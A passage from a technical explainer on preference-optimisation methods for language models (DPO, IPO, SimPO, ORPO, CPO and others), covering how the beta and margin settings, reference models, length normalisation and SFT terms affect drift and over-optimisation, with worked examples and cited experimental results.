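Earlier training recipes for both models had used β = 0.1. Both did better with a smaller β, which weakens the constraint, but halving β from its best value hurt them. Mistral scored highest at 0.01 and lost almost four points at 0.005. Tulu 2 scored highest at 0.02, fell below its starting score at 0.01 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. A smaller model, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, also did best at 0.02 but didn't degenerate until β reached 0.001.

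β affects how far a model moves during a training run of ordinary length, and a large enough value can prevent collapse. But a value that is safe for one model can harm another. Liu and colleagues tried stronger reference models and found that the best value also depends on which one is used.

As with Mistral, Tulu 2's own probabilities ranked more pairs correctly as β fell. At β = 0.005, they ranked 68% of held-out pairs correctly, the best result in the column, even though the model could no longer write usable answers. Its implicit reward was still right on 75% of pairs. Ranking accuracy measures how a model scores existing responses, which are normal text regardless of what the model itself writes, so a developer who monitored only held-out pairs could miss the failure.

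### Large changes to single tokens

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and DPO uses only that sum. The sum changes by −30 nats whether every token in a 300-token response loses 0.1 nats or one token loses 30 and the rest stay the same. The first change would be hard to notice in the model's writing, while the second almost eliminates that token in its context.

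Liu and colleagues looked for such uneven changes by comparing token probabilities on held-out responses before and after DPO, averaging the change for each token in the vocabulary. Probabilities generally fell, but a small share of tokens changed far more than the rest, and this share grew as β decreased. An average change of −10 nats in log probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely.

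Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its answer, lost the most probability. Its probability fell further when β was smaller, which made the answers longer. With β = 0.01, Mistral's answers were about 75% longer than before DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that such extreme changes in token probability partly explain why training becomes unstable at low β.

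They say the problem arises because the constraint applies to whole sequences. An explicit KL penalty might not prevent such a change either, because it increases only slightly when the model stops choosing a likely option. For example, if the reference model would end an answer at a certain point with probability 0.9, and the trained model almost never does but keeps the relative probabilities of the other tokens, the KL divergence at that point is only about 2.3 nats. The explicit penalty would still have an advantage over DPO, because it would also apply to any unusual text that followed, which DPO never samples.

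### Over-optimisation during training

If the DPO loss held a model at a fixed distance from the reference, the KL divergence between them would level off during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tracked this divergence for DPO, IPO and SLiC. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during one pass through the data and again at its end.

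The divergence rose almost continuously. Under weak constraints, most models performed best within the first quarter of the pass and then got worse as they moved further from the reference. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than the larger ones at the same settings and started getting worse almost immediately.

IPO ended with lower KL divergences than DPO at the same nominal constraint, as expected from its fixed target. It also over-optimised less, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. These results support the argument about one-sided preferences, but the smaller IPO models still deteriorated, so an infinite target gap can't be the only cause.

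A formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had introduced for RLHF also fitted the win rates of all three methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, performance follows

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the setting. At small distances the first term dominates and performance rises. It peaks where log d equals a/b − 1 and then declines. For the direct methods, this curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than they support this exact formula. Tests with Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue gave the same general pattern for DPO and SLiC.

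Response length explains only part of the decline. Correcting for it in the training objective changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse.

For DPO and SLiC, win rates had almost no correlation with either the training loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward. For IPO, win rates rose weakly with accuracy, but only because larger models had higher values of both. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust the loss, arguing that DPO and RLHF share an objective only under a particular assumption. When that assumption fails, DPO instead optimises the model's advantage relative to the reference, and the loss curve looks no different.

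A more recent measurement shows that the KL divergence can level off, at least when training includes another anchor. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports eight runs of a version of DPO that normalises for length and adds SFT to help the model retain existing skills. The mean KL divergence was 0.022 nats per token when the margin reached 1, 0.057 at 3 and 0.083 at 5. By the end of training, the margin had grown to about 7, but the divergence was 0.082.

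These values are roughly a tenth of the lowest per-token figure for DPO in Song and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies measured divergence on different text. Song and colleagues used text that the trained models wrote themselves, while *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used only correct answers to an information-extraction task and notes that drift may be larger on other tasks. Its plateau shows that the margin can grow without increasing drift on familiar text. Since the method also included SFT, the result doesn't show that DPO's reference terms alone would have produced the plateau.

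## What takes the reference model's place in SimPO?

DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed relative to the reference model. SimPO scores it by its current probability under the model in training, averaged over tokens, so there is no second model to compare with. For a response of |y| tokens, the implicit reward is

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

Meng and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and subtracted a positive constant γ, the target margin. The loss on one pair is

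L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

The DPO loss has the same form once its reference terms are grouped together, except that DPO subtracts γ_ref, which varies from pair to pair, while SimPO subtracts a constant γ. SimPO also has to divide by response length explicitly, because it lacks the reference subtraction that removes most of the effect of length in DPO.

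Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −160, while the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −70. The chosen response's total is 90 nats lower, mostly because the response is longer. Its average per token is only 0.1 nats lower, at −0.8 compared with −0.7. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the expression inside σ is −0.2 − 1.6 = −1.8, and the loss is 1.95.

That expression reaches zero when the chosen response leads by γ/β nats per token. The loss is then log 2 and still falling, so γ is a target only in a loose sense. Meng and colleagues tuned both constants separately for each starting model:

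| Starting model | β | γ | γ/β (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned on public data | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned by its developer | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned on public data | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned by its developer | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a better reward model choosing the pairs | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

A lead of 0.8 nats per token means that the tokens of the chosen response are typically 2.2 times as probable as those of the rejected one, while a lead of 0.12 makes them only 1.13 times as probable.

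### Scoring responses by what the model would write

Meng and colleagues designed this reward to remove the mismatch in DPO between the implicit reward and the probabilities the model uses to generate text. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a constant, so the two always rank a pair of responses the same way. On held-out pairs, SimPO's reward matched the preference labels more often than DPO's did.

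In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen et al. (2024) trace the mismatch to the DPO objective, which they consider poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability c nats lower than the rejected one, DPO reverses the order only once the loss on that pair drops below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and a deficit of 100 nats, this threshold is about 0.00005. Chen et al. found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's order in practice.

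However, SimPO's reward matches generation only approximately. A model that samples its answers produces each response in proportion to its total probability, which depends on length, and Meng and colleagues describe the average log-likelihood as only approximately the metric that guides generation. Ranking responses correctly also doesn't guarantee good text. Tulu 2, for example, ranked pairs best at the value of β that ruined its writing. But Chen et al. found a strong correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate when the model is close to its reference.

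SimPO's practical savings over an ordinary implementation of DPO were modest, at about 20% of running time and about 10% of peak memory per GPU. Computing DPO's reference probabilities in advance would remove the memory advantage.

### A uniform distribution as the anchor

Meng and colleagues arrived at SimPO by changing DPO's reward, without deriving it from an objective like the one behind DPO. Liu and colleagues supplied such an objective for the simplest loss without a reference model, which has neither length normalisation nor a target margin. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy:

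maximise E[ r(x,y) ] + β · H( π(·|x) ), where H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) · log π(y|x)

Reinforcement learning with this bonus is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The steps of the DPO derivation carry over, with π_ref missing from each. The best model for a given reward is

π*(y|x) = exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp( r(x,y)/β )

and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log π*(y|x) + β log Z(x)

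As in DPO, the last term cancels when two responses are compared, which leaves the loss

L = −log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) )

This objective still has an anchor of a kind. Suppose there are N possible responses, and let u be the uniform distribution that gives each of them probability 1/N. Then

KL( π ‖ u ) = log N − H(π)

Since log N is fixed, rewarding entropy is the same as penalising distance from the uniform distribution. Dropping π_ref from the loss therefore amounts to replacing the reference model with one that assigns every possible text the same probability. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) built on this result to interpret SimPO and extended the derivation to rankings of more than two responses.

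Under a uniform anchor, two responses with equal rewards end up with equal probabilities, whatever the starting model thought of them. The three-response example shows the change, with β = 1 in both cases:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum with KL penalty | Optimum with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.576 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.212 |
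| KL from starting model | 0 | | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The entropy optimum does not preserve the starting model's odds of 3 to 2 between B and C. It is still closer to the starting model than the KL-penalised optimum is, because the starting probabilities were nearly uniform.

A language model's distribution over responses is far from uniform. Suppose C is a garbled response with a starting probability of one in a million, and A and B share the rest equally. The KL-penalised optimum gives C a probability of about one in two million, and its divergence is still 0.11 nats. The entropy optimum is the same as before, so under it the model writes the garbled response 21% of the time, and the divergence is 2.5 nats.

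The effect would be extreme for responses of realistic length. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. If fluent writing allowed three options at every position, about 10⁴⁸ of them would be fluent. With β = 0.1, fluent responses would then need a reward 97 points higher than that of gibberish to make up half of the output. A response with a reward three points higher is already preferred in 95% of comparisons, so preference labels could hardly establish a gap of 97 points.

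### What the derivation doesn't supply

Çağatan and Akgün state that length normalisation and the target margin do not follow from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. They call both "post-hoc empirical modifications" and describe the first as scaling β by response length. This changes nothing important when two responses have the same length, but when their lengths differ, putting β/|y| into the reward formula leaves the terms (β/|y_w|) log Z(x) and (β/|y_l|) log Z(x), which no longer cancel.

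The target margin γ invalidates a different part of the argument, because two responses' chances of beating each other no longer add up to one. If their rewards are equal and γ is 1, for example, SimPO's formula gives each a 27% chance. Minimising the loss then exaggerates the labelers' preferences. In the three-response example, labelers choose A over B 73% of the time. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the loss is lowest when the rewards for A and B differ by 1.65 instead of 1, which corresponds to a preference of 84%. The optimal probabilities become 0.722 for A and 0.139 for each of the others.

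In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to derive γ from the uniform distribution. They replaced π_ref in the DPO loss with that distribution and identified γ with β times the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under it. But a distribution that is uniform over the vocabulary gives every token the same probability, so this difference is zero after length normalisation. To explain why it should be positive, they also assume that the two responses differ in their probability of selection because a reward model scored one of them higher. The uniform distribution therefore accounts for the missing reference model, but γ remains a separate choice.

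These additions matter a great deal in practice. Meng and colleagues removed each in turn and also tried length normalisation in DPO. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral, public data | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
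| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO on both models. The model fine-tuned on public data produced long, repetitive text, with answers about 26% longer on AlpacaEval 2 and 22% longer on Arena-Hard. This happens because, when the chosen response is the longer one, its total log-probability starts far below that of the rejected response, and training has to inflate the probability of long text to raise it above. When the chosen response was the shorter one, the model trained without normalisation often still gave it the lower reward per token. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

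Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained their Mistral model with the plain loss. Its answers became 3.6 times as long as before, compared with 1.75 times for DPO. It ranked 69.7% of held-out pairs correctly by its own probabilities, compared with 60.5% for the best DPO model, but its answers scored lower. The best value of β was 100. At that value, a lead of only 0.05 nats over a whole response reduces a pair's weight in the gradient to 0.007, so a pair has almost no effect on training once the model ranks it correctly.

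Removing γ cost 4.7 points on the first Mistral model and 1.2 on the second. The smaller drop on the second is unsurprising, since its tuned value of γ was only 0.3, compared with 1.6 for the first. On the first model, DPO with length normalisation (last row of the table) almost matched SimPO, so most of SimPO's advantage there may come from handling length better rather than from removing the reference model. On the second model, which is instruction-tuned, chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths, and the same change made DPO worse.

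### How β and γ shape training

β multiplies the reward, but changing it does more than rescale the gradient. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, point out that it also changes which pairs the model learns from. With γ left aside, a pair contributes to the gradient in proportion to β · σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the chosen response's lead in nats per token:

| | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
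| Chosen response 0.5 behind | 1.46 | 4.62 | 9.93 |
| Level | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Chosen response 0.5 ahead | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

At β = 2, a pair in the wrong order counts 2.7 times as much as one that is equally far apart in the right order, and at β = 10 it counts 148 times as much. A large β therefore concentrates training on pairs the model ranks wrongly and gives almost no weight to pairs the model already separates well.

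Meng and colleagues found that raising the target margin γ steadily improved the accuracy of the reward on held-out pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell. Larger values also reduced the average likelihood of chosen responses, and raising γ too far could make the model degenerate.

Fan and colleagues argue that the right γ depends on how far apart the responses in a dataset are. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two kinds of pairs. On pairs with small reward gaps and β = 2, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with large gaps and β = 10, the same change lowered it slightly, from 31.5% to 30.2%. Because β also differed, the contrast may not be due to the gaps alone. In the first case the target lead fell from 3 nats per token to 0.5, while in the second it was never above 0.6. A lead of 3 nats per token would require the chosen response's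 tokens to be typically 20 times as probable as the rejected one's, which might harm training on any dataset.

### Why training need not reach the optimum

The maximum-entropy optimum describes a model that has fitted comparisons among all possible responses. Actual training makes a limited number of small changes to a model that already writes well. The gradient of the SimPO loss shows what those changes are. If m is the margin between the two implicit rewards, then

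∇L_SimPO = −β · σ(γ − m) · [ (1/|y_w|) ∇log π(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

As in DPO, each update favours the chosen response over the rejected one. Meng and colleagues point out two differences. First, SimPO divides by length, so a 400-token response has the same total weight as a 100-token one. In DPO, the longer response contributes four times as many equally weighted terms and can dominate the update. Second, the weight on each pair, σ(γ − m), depends on how the current model ranks the pair, regardless of how the starting model ranked it.

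DPO starts with equal weights on the two pairs used earlier to illustrate γ_ref, which have log-probabilities of −120 and −100 in opposite orders. If each response has 100 tokens, SimPO's settings for the first Mistral model give an initial weight of 0.88 to the wrongly ordered pair and 0.77 to the other. The correctly ordered pair still has a high weight because its lead of 0.2 nats per token is well short of the target of 0.8. Its weight doesn't fall to 0.12 until the lead reaches 1.8 nats per token, or 180 nats in total. DPO with β = 0.1 reaches that weight once the lead has grown by 20 nats relative to the reference model's. At these settings, SimPO's updates shrink so late that the model is more likely to stop changing because the run ends than because the loss has little left to correct.

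The pull towards uniformity shows up when labels conflict. Suppose labelers are evenly split between B and C in the three-response example, and the model starts with its old odds of 3 to 2 in favor of B. With β = 1 and no target margin, a label for B has a weight of 0.4 and a label for C has a weight of 0.6, so the updates together move B and C towards equal probability. In DPO, both labels have a weight of 0.5 at the start and their updates cancel, so the odds stay at 3 to 2.

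SimPO's updates act directly only on responses that the dataset compares. Labelers don't compare fluent text with gibberish, so no SimPO update directly raises the probability of gibberish. The starting model made it extremely unlikely, and it can stay that way unless training on other text happens to make it more likely. This protection comes from the starting parameters and the choice of data, so DPO has it too.

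The protection is limited because nothing in the loss brings the model back if it drifts. Çağatan and Akgün compare a KL penalty with an entropy bonus, both applied explicitly to the model's own samples. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference, but the entropy bonus grows whenever the model gives its responses lower probability, regardless of where the model started. In their online experiments, the entropy bonus often failed to prevent over-optimisation.

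They suggest that SimPO works better on fixed pairs because a constant γ can replace the reference model's contribution to the DPO loss. During DPO training on Reddit summaries, the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, γ_ref, stayed within a fairly narrow range. But they plotted batch averages, which hide differences between individual pairs. Wu and colleagues plotted the same quantity, saw random fluctuations, and concluded that the reference model does not reliably distinguish good responses from bad ones. Both interpretations miss the purpose of γ_ref in the derivation of DPO, which is to preserve the starting model's odds even when they have nothing to do with preference.

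One way to limit drift is to put some of the reference model back. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, note that Z(x) cancels from both the DPO and the SimPO loss, so neither keeps the total probability of a pair from falling. Their variant of SimPO, N-SimPO, adds the penalty

λ · ( log [ (p_w + p_l) / (p_ref,w + p_ref,l) ] )²

where each p is the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token, and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when the trained model gives the pair the same total as the reference model does, so probability can still move from the rejected response to the chosen one. In training on UltraFeedback, it lowered the likelihood of rejected responses considerably without making the chosen ones less likely.

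### How far SimPO moves from the starting model

Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence between SimPO models and their starting model stayed "reasonably small" during training. Raising β reduced it for both SimPO and DPO, though more sharply for DPO at high values. On the first Mistral model, a smaller β gave better answers despite the larger divergence. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile.

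The SimPO paper gives three reasons for the low divergence: the learning rate is small, the preference data cover many subjects and tasks, and large language models can learn from new data without forgetting much of what they knew. SimPO's learning rates were between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, 20 to 67 times lower than the rate used for SFT, and one pass through UltraFeedback takes only about 500 updates. The other two reasons are plausible, but the divergence measurements don't test them separately.

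The measurement can also miss large changes in the model's own output, because Meng and colleagues computed the divergence on chosen responses from a held-out set, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to responses the model generates. Suppose a model came to give half its probability to one odd response whose log-probability under the starting model was −100, and kept the odds among all other responses the same. The log-probability of each held-out response would fall by only 0.69 nats, which is barely noticeable over a few hundred tokens, but the true divergence would be about 49 nats. A low value on held-out responses shows that the model still gives good text about the same probability as before.

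Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they warn that without explicit regularisation SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, in which a model reaches a low loss while its text degenerates. Çağatan and Akgün saw over-optimisation when they used SimPO to train a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for DPO on this task, SimPO over-optimised at every value of the target margin γ they tried, and larger margins made it worse. It performed much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. They conclude that controlling the learning rate "can act as an anchor", although models trained this way can still over-optimise.

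## What takes the reference model's place in ORPO?

ORPO adds ordinary SFT on the chosen responses to its preference loss, whereas SimPO relies on small updates to keep the model near its starting point. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to train a pretrained model in a single stage, both to answer prompts and to prefer some answers to others.

The ORPO paper starts from its finding that SFT on chosen responses also makes rejected ones more likely. Some rejected responses even had higher log-probabilities than the chosen ones. Earlier researchers had reduced repetition by penalising the probability of recently used tokens. ORPO penalises the rejected response as a whole, so nobody has to list unwanted tokens.

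### An SFT term plus an odds ratio

ORPO scores a response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp( (1/|y|) · log π(y|x) )

A response of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −70 has p = 0.50. The odds of a response are p/(1 − p), so odds of 1 correspond to p = 0.5 and odds of 9 to p = 0.9. Writing p_w and p_l for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss on one pair is

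L_ORPO = −log p_w − λ · log σ( log [ p_w/(1 − p_w) ] − log [ p_l/(1 − p_l) ] )

The first part is the SFT term. The second, weighted by λ, falls as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. Hong and colleagues describe the odds as how much more likely the model is to generate a response than not. This is only loosely true, because p is a typical probability per token, while the probability of the whole response in this example is about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

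The pair used earlier to illustrate SimPO has average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −0.7 nats per token, so p_w is 0.45 and p_l is 0.50. The SFT term is 0.80, and the odds-ratio term is 0.79 before weighting. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.88, about nine tenths of it from SFT.

### The gradient

The log-odds are log p − log(1 − p). The gradient of log(1 − p) is −[p/(1 − p)] · ∇log p, so

∇log [ p/(1 − p) ] = [ 1 + p/(1 − p) ] · ∇log p = ∇log p / (1 − p)

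The gradient of the whole loss is therefore

∇L_ORPO = −∇log p_w − λ · δ · [ ∇log p_w/(1 − p_w) − ∇log p_l/(1 − p_l) ]

where δ = 1/(1 + odds_w/odds_l). The factor δ works like the weight on a pair in DPO. It is one half when the two responses have equal odds and approaches zero as the chosen response pulls ahead.

The factor 1/(1 − p) is new. It is 1.1 when p is 0.1, 2 when p is 0.5 and 10 when p is 0.9, so it strengthens the update most for responses that are already likely under the model. In their March 2024 preprint, Hong and colleagues incorrectly wrote that the denominator amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low.

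If both responses have p = 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the loss pushes the chosen response's average log-probability up with a weight of 1.1 and the rejected one's down with a weight of 0.1. In SimPO the two weights are always equal. After the model has learned to rank the pair correctly, the gradient from ORPO's odds-ratio term shrinks, but the SFT term keeps its full weight.

The odds-ratio term is similar to SimPO's loss. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) showed that when the two responses have similar scores, the term is close to SimPO's loss with no target margin and 1/(1 − p_l) in place of β. At p_l = 0.5 this gives an effective β of 2, about the value Meng and colleagues chose by tuning. The SFT term is therefore the larger difference between the two methods.

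### Why odds and not probabilities?

A simpler loss would compare log p_w with log p_l directly. Hong and colleagues argue that this suppresses rejected responses too strongly when SFT and preference training happen together. The model has not yet adapted to the kind of text in the dataset, so sharply lowering the probability of tokens in rejected responses could make its output degenerate.

The size of the effect depends on how likely the chosen response is. The table shows how low p_l must go for the contrast term to fall to 0.05:

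| p of the chosen response | p_l needed with odds ratio | p_l needed with probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 |

The odds ratio is much gentler than the probability ratio at a probability of 0.9 and almost the same at 0.1. To illustrate their argument, Hong and colleagues drew pairs of probabilities uniformly between zero and one and showed that the log odds ratio spreads more widely than the log probability ratio. Real responses don't have uniformly distributed probabilities, so their training experiment is better evidence. On UltraFeedback, with the same settings for both losses, the probability ratio quickly pushed the average log-probability of rejected responses below −4 per token, which means a typical token had a probability of less than 2%. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

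The comparison doesn't show that odds are essential, because multiplying the log probability ratio by a larger β would also reduce the gap needed for a low loss. The scale of the odds ratio also needs tuning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) multiplied the log odds ratio by a tunable β and gained about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

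### Anchoring to data

An SFT term also pulls the model towards a distribution, but in general a different one from the reference model. For a given prompt, let π_w be the distribution that the chosen responses come from. The average SFT loss on whole responses is

E[ −log π(y_w|x) ] = KL( π_w ‖ π ) + H(π_w)

Training cannot change the entropy H(π_w), so it reduces KL(π_w ‖ π), the divergence from the chosen responses' distribution to the model's. ORPO's division by length shifts the target towards shorter responses, but the target still doesn't depend on the starting model. The penalty in RLHF, by contrast, is KL(π ‖ π_ref).

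Whether the SFT term preserves the starting model's behaviour depends on where the data came from. In the three-response example, the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the data are samples from that model, the SFT loss is lowest when those probabilities stay the same, so the term keeps the model close to its starting point. If someone instead draws two samples each time and keeps A if it appears, or the first sample otherwise, the loss is lowest at 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. This favours A but preserves the odds of 3 to 2 between B and C. If the data came from another model that always answered C, the SFT term would raise C's probability towards one, even though the starting model gave C least often.

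The SFT term also acts directly only on prompts in the dataset. A dataset of English chat contains no legal French, so the term can affect the model's legal French only through shared parameters. An explicit KL penalty has a similar gap if developers compute it only on the training prompts, but for those prompts it covers whatever the model writes. The SFT term covers only the responses in the dataset. Like a divergence measured on held-out responses, it would change little if the model shifted a large share of its probability to one odd answer.

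### CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF

An anchor to data is useful when the data are better than the starting model. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, applied the idea to machine translation. They trained ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, on 22,000 sentence pairs. Most source sentences had three translations, by a human, GPT-4 and ALMA itself, and the researchers used two evaluation models to select the best and the worst. One evaluator scored ALMA's translations into English above the human ones 73% of the time, so imitating the human translations would have limited the model.

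The resulting method, CPO, adds an SFT term to the DPO loss with a uniform reference model. To justify the uniform distribution, Xu and colleagues treat the reference model as the ideal translator that training should reach, whereas DPO normally uses the checkpoint from which training starts. They prove that, under this assumption, the loss with a uniform reference is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. They also require KL(π_w ‖ π) to stay small to keep the model near the preferred translations, which leads to the SFT term. The derivation contains no penalty for moving away from the original ALMA model.

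The trained model matched or exceeded GPT-4 and the winners of a translation competition on several test sets. Xu and colleagues updated only 0.1% of the parameters, which may also have limited how much the model changed. Researchers still use CPO for translation, as in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026). *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) describes combining CPO's SFT term with SimPO's loss.

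In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used data much closer to the starting model. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and applied the SFT term to either the human-written summary from the earlier SFT data or the best of eight summaries sampled from the SFT model. They say that the term keeps the model close to the SFT model, as a KL penalty would, without a second copy in memory. The claim is plausible here because the SFT model had either learned from the targets or generated them. The choice of target made little difference. A ranking model preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones 86.2% of the time with human-written targets and 85.5% with sampled ones.

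The SFT term did not always make training stable. When the preference pairs came from other models, the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Training converged reliably when the pairs were sampled from the SFT model. Both versions used the same kind of SFT term, so the source of the pairs also mattered.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) compares two ways of limiting how much a model changes. SLiC-HF uses an SFT term weighted by λ, and a larger λ holds the model closer to the target responses. The other method uses the log-ratio to a reference model, controlled by β, and a larger β holds the model closer to the reference model. In ORPO, λ multiplies the contrast term instead of the SFT term, so a larger λ weakens the SFT term's relative influence.

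*RRHF* (2023) ranks responses by average log-probability and applies SFT to the best one. Its ranking loss is zero for a pair in the right order, but a misordered pair keeps the same weight however small the error. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) argues that this weight can be too large, and notes that RRHF performed much worse with its ranking loss multiplied by 10 or 100.

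The four losses differ in when the contrast stops and in which responses the SFT term uses. Here ℓ stands for a response's average log-probability per token:

| Method | Contrast between the responses | When the contrast stops | Target of the SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | max(0, ℓ_l − ℓ_w) | Once the order is right | Best response |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) | Once the lead reaches δ | SFT example or the SFT model's best sample |
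| CPO | −log σ( β log π(y_w) − β log π(y_l) ) | Fades but never stops | Chosen response |
| ORPO | −log σ( log odds_w − log odds_l ) | Fades but never stops | Chosen response |

The δ in SLiC-HF's loss is a fixed margin, unrelated to the weight δ in ORPO's gradient.

### ORPO's original results

Hong and colleagues trained three pretrained models with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone. They tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and on its predecessor, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The scores are win rates:

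| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | SFT, then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | ORPO, λ = 0.25 | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Developer's chat version, with RLHF | 71.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | ORPO, λ = 0.2 | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Zephyr β, with SFT and DPO | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 87.9% | 11.3% |
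| Mistral, 7 billion | ORPO, λ = 0.1, cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

One stage of training was thus enough to turn a pretrained model into a capable chat model. ORPO also needs two forward passes for each preference pair, while ordinary DPO needs four.

The results are weaker evidence that ORPO is better than DPO. The Llama 2 chat model and Zephyr were trained on different data from the ORPO models. Hong and colleagues also trained their own DPO models for up to three passes, but with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the highest rate that Meng and colleagues used for SimPO. They could not evaluate the output of their Llama 2 models trained with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO. In smaller experiments with OPT models on dialogue data, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's 42% of the time at 125 million parameters and 71% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback the figures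 were 49% and 58%.

The value of λ determined how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses changed during training. With Mistral and λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely while the gap between them widened, so even a loss with an SFT term can make chosen responses less likely. The model trained with λ = 1.0 also did worse than the one trained with 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning questions, but better on humanities questions and role-play. Hong and colleagues suggest that a strong contrast makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses in the dataset.

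They also noticed that the Mistral models were weak at coding and mathematics, and suspected that UltraFeedback contained too little of either. One would expect this weakness from training that follows the dataset, but without scores for the pretrained model, we can't tell whether ORPO removed skills or failed to bring them out.

To measure diversity, Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and computed how similar the answers' embeddings (numerical representations of their content) were. Higher values mean less variety:

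| Model | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2, SFT then DPO | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2, ORPO | 0.90 | 0.51 |

ORPO's answers to the same prompt were more alike, and its answers to different prompts were more distinct. Hong and colleagues interpreted the second result as a sign that the answers were more specific to the instruction. The first result is consistent with the SFT term. When a dataset has one chosen response per prompt, that term is lowest when the model gives that response all the probability. The Llama 2 comparison is weak evidence because of the trouble with the DPO model's output. The experiment also left out the pretrained models, so it cannot show how much of their variety remained after training.

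### One stage or two?

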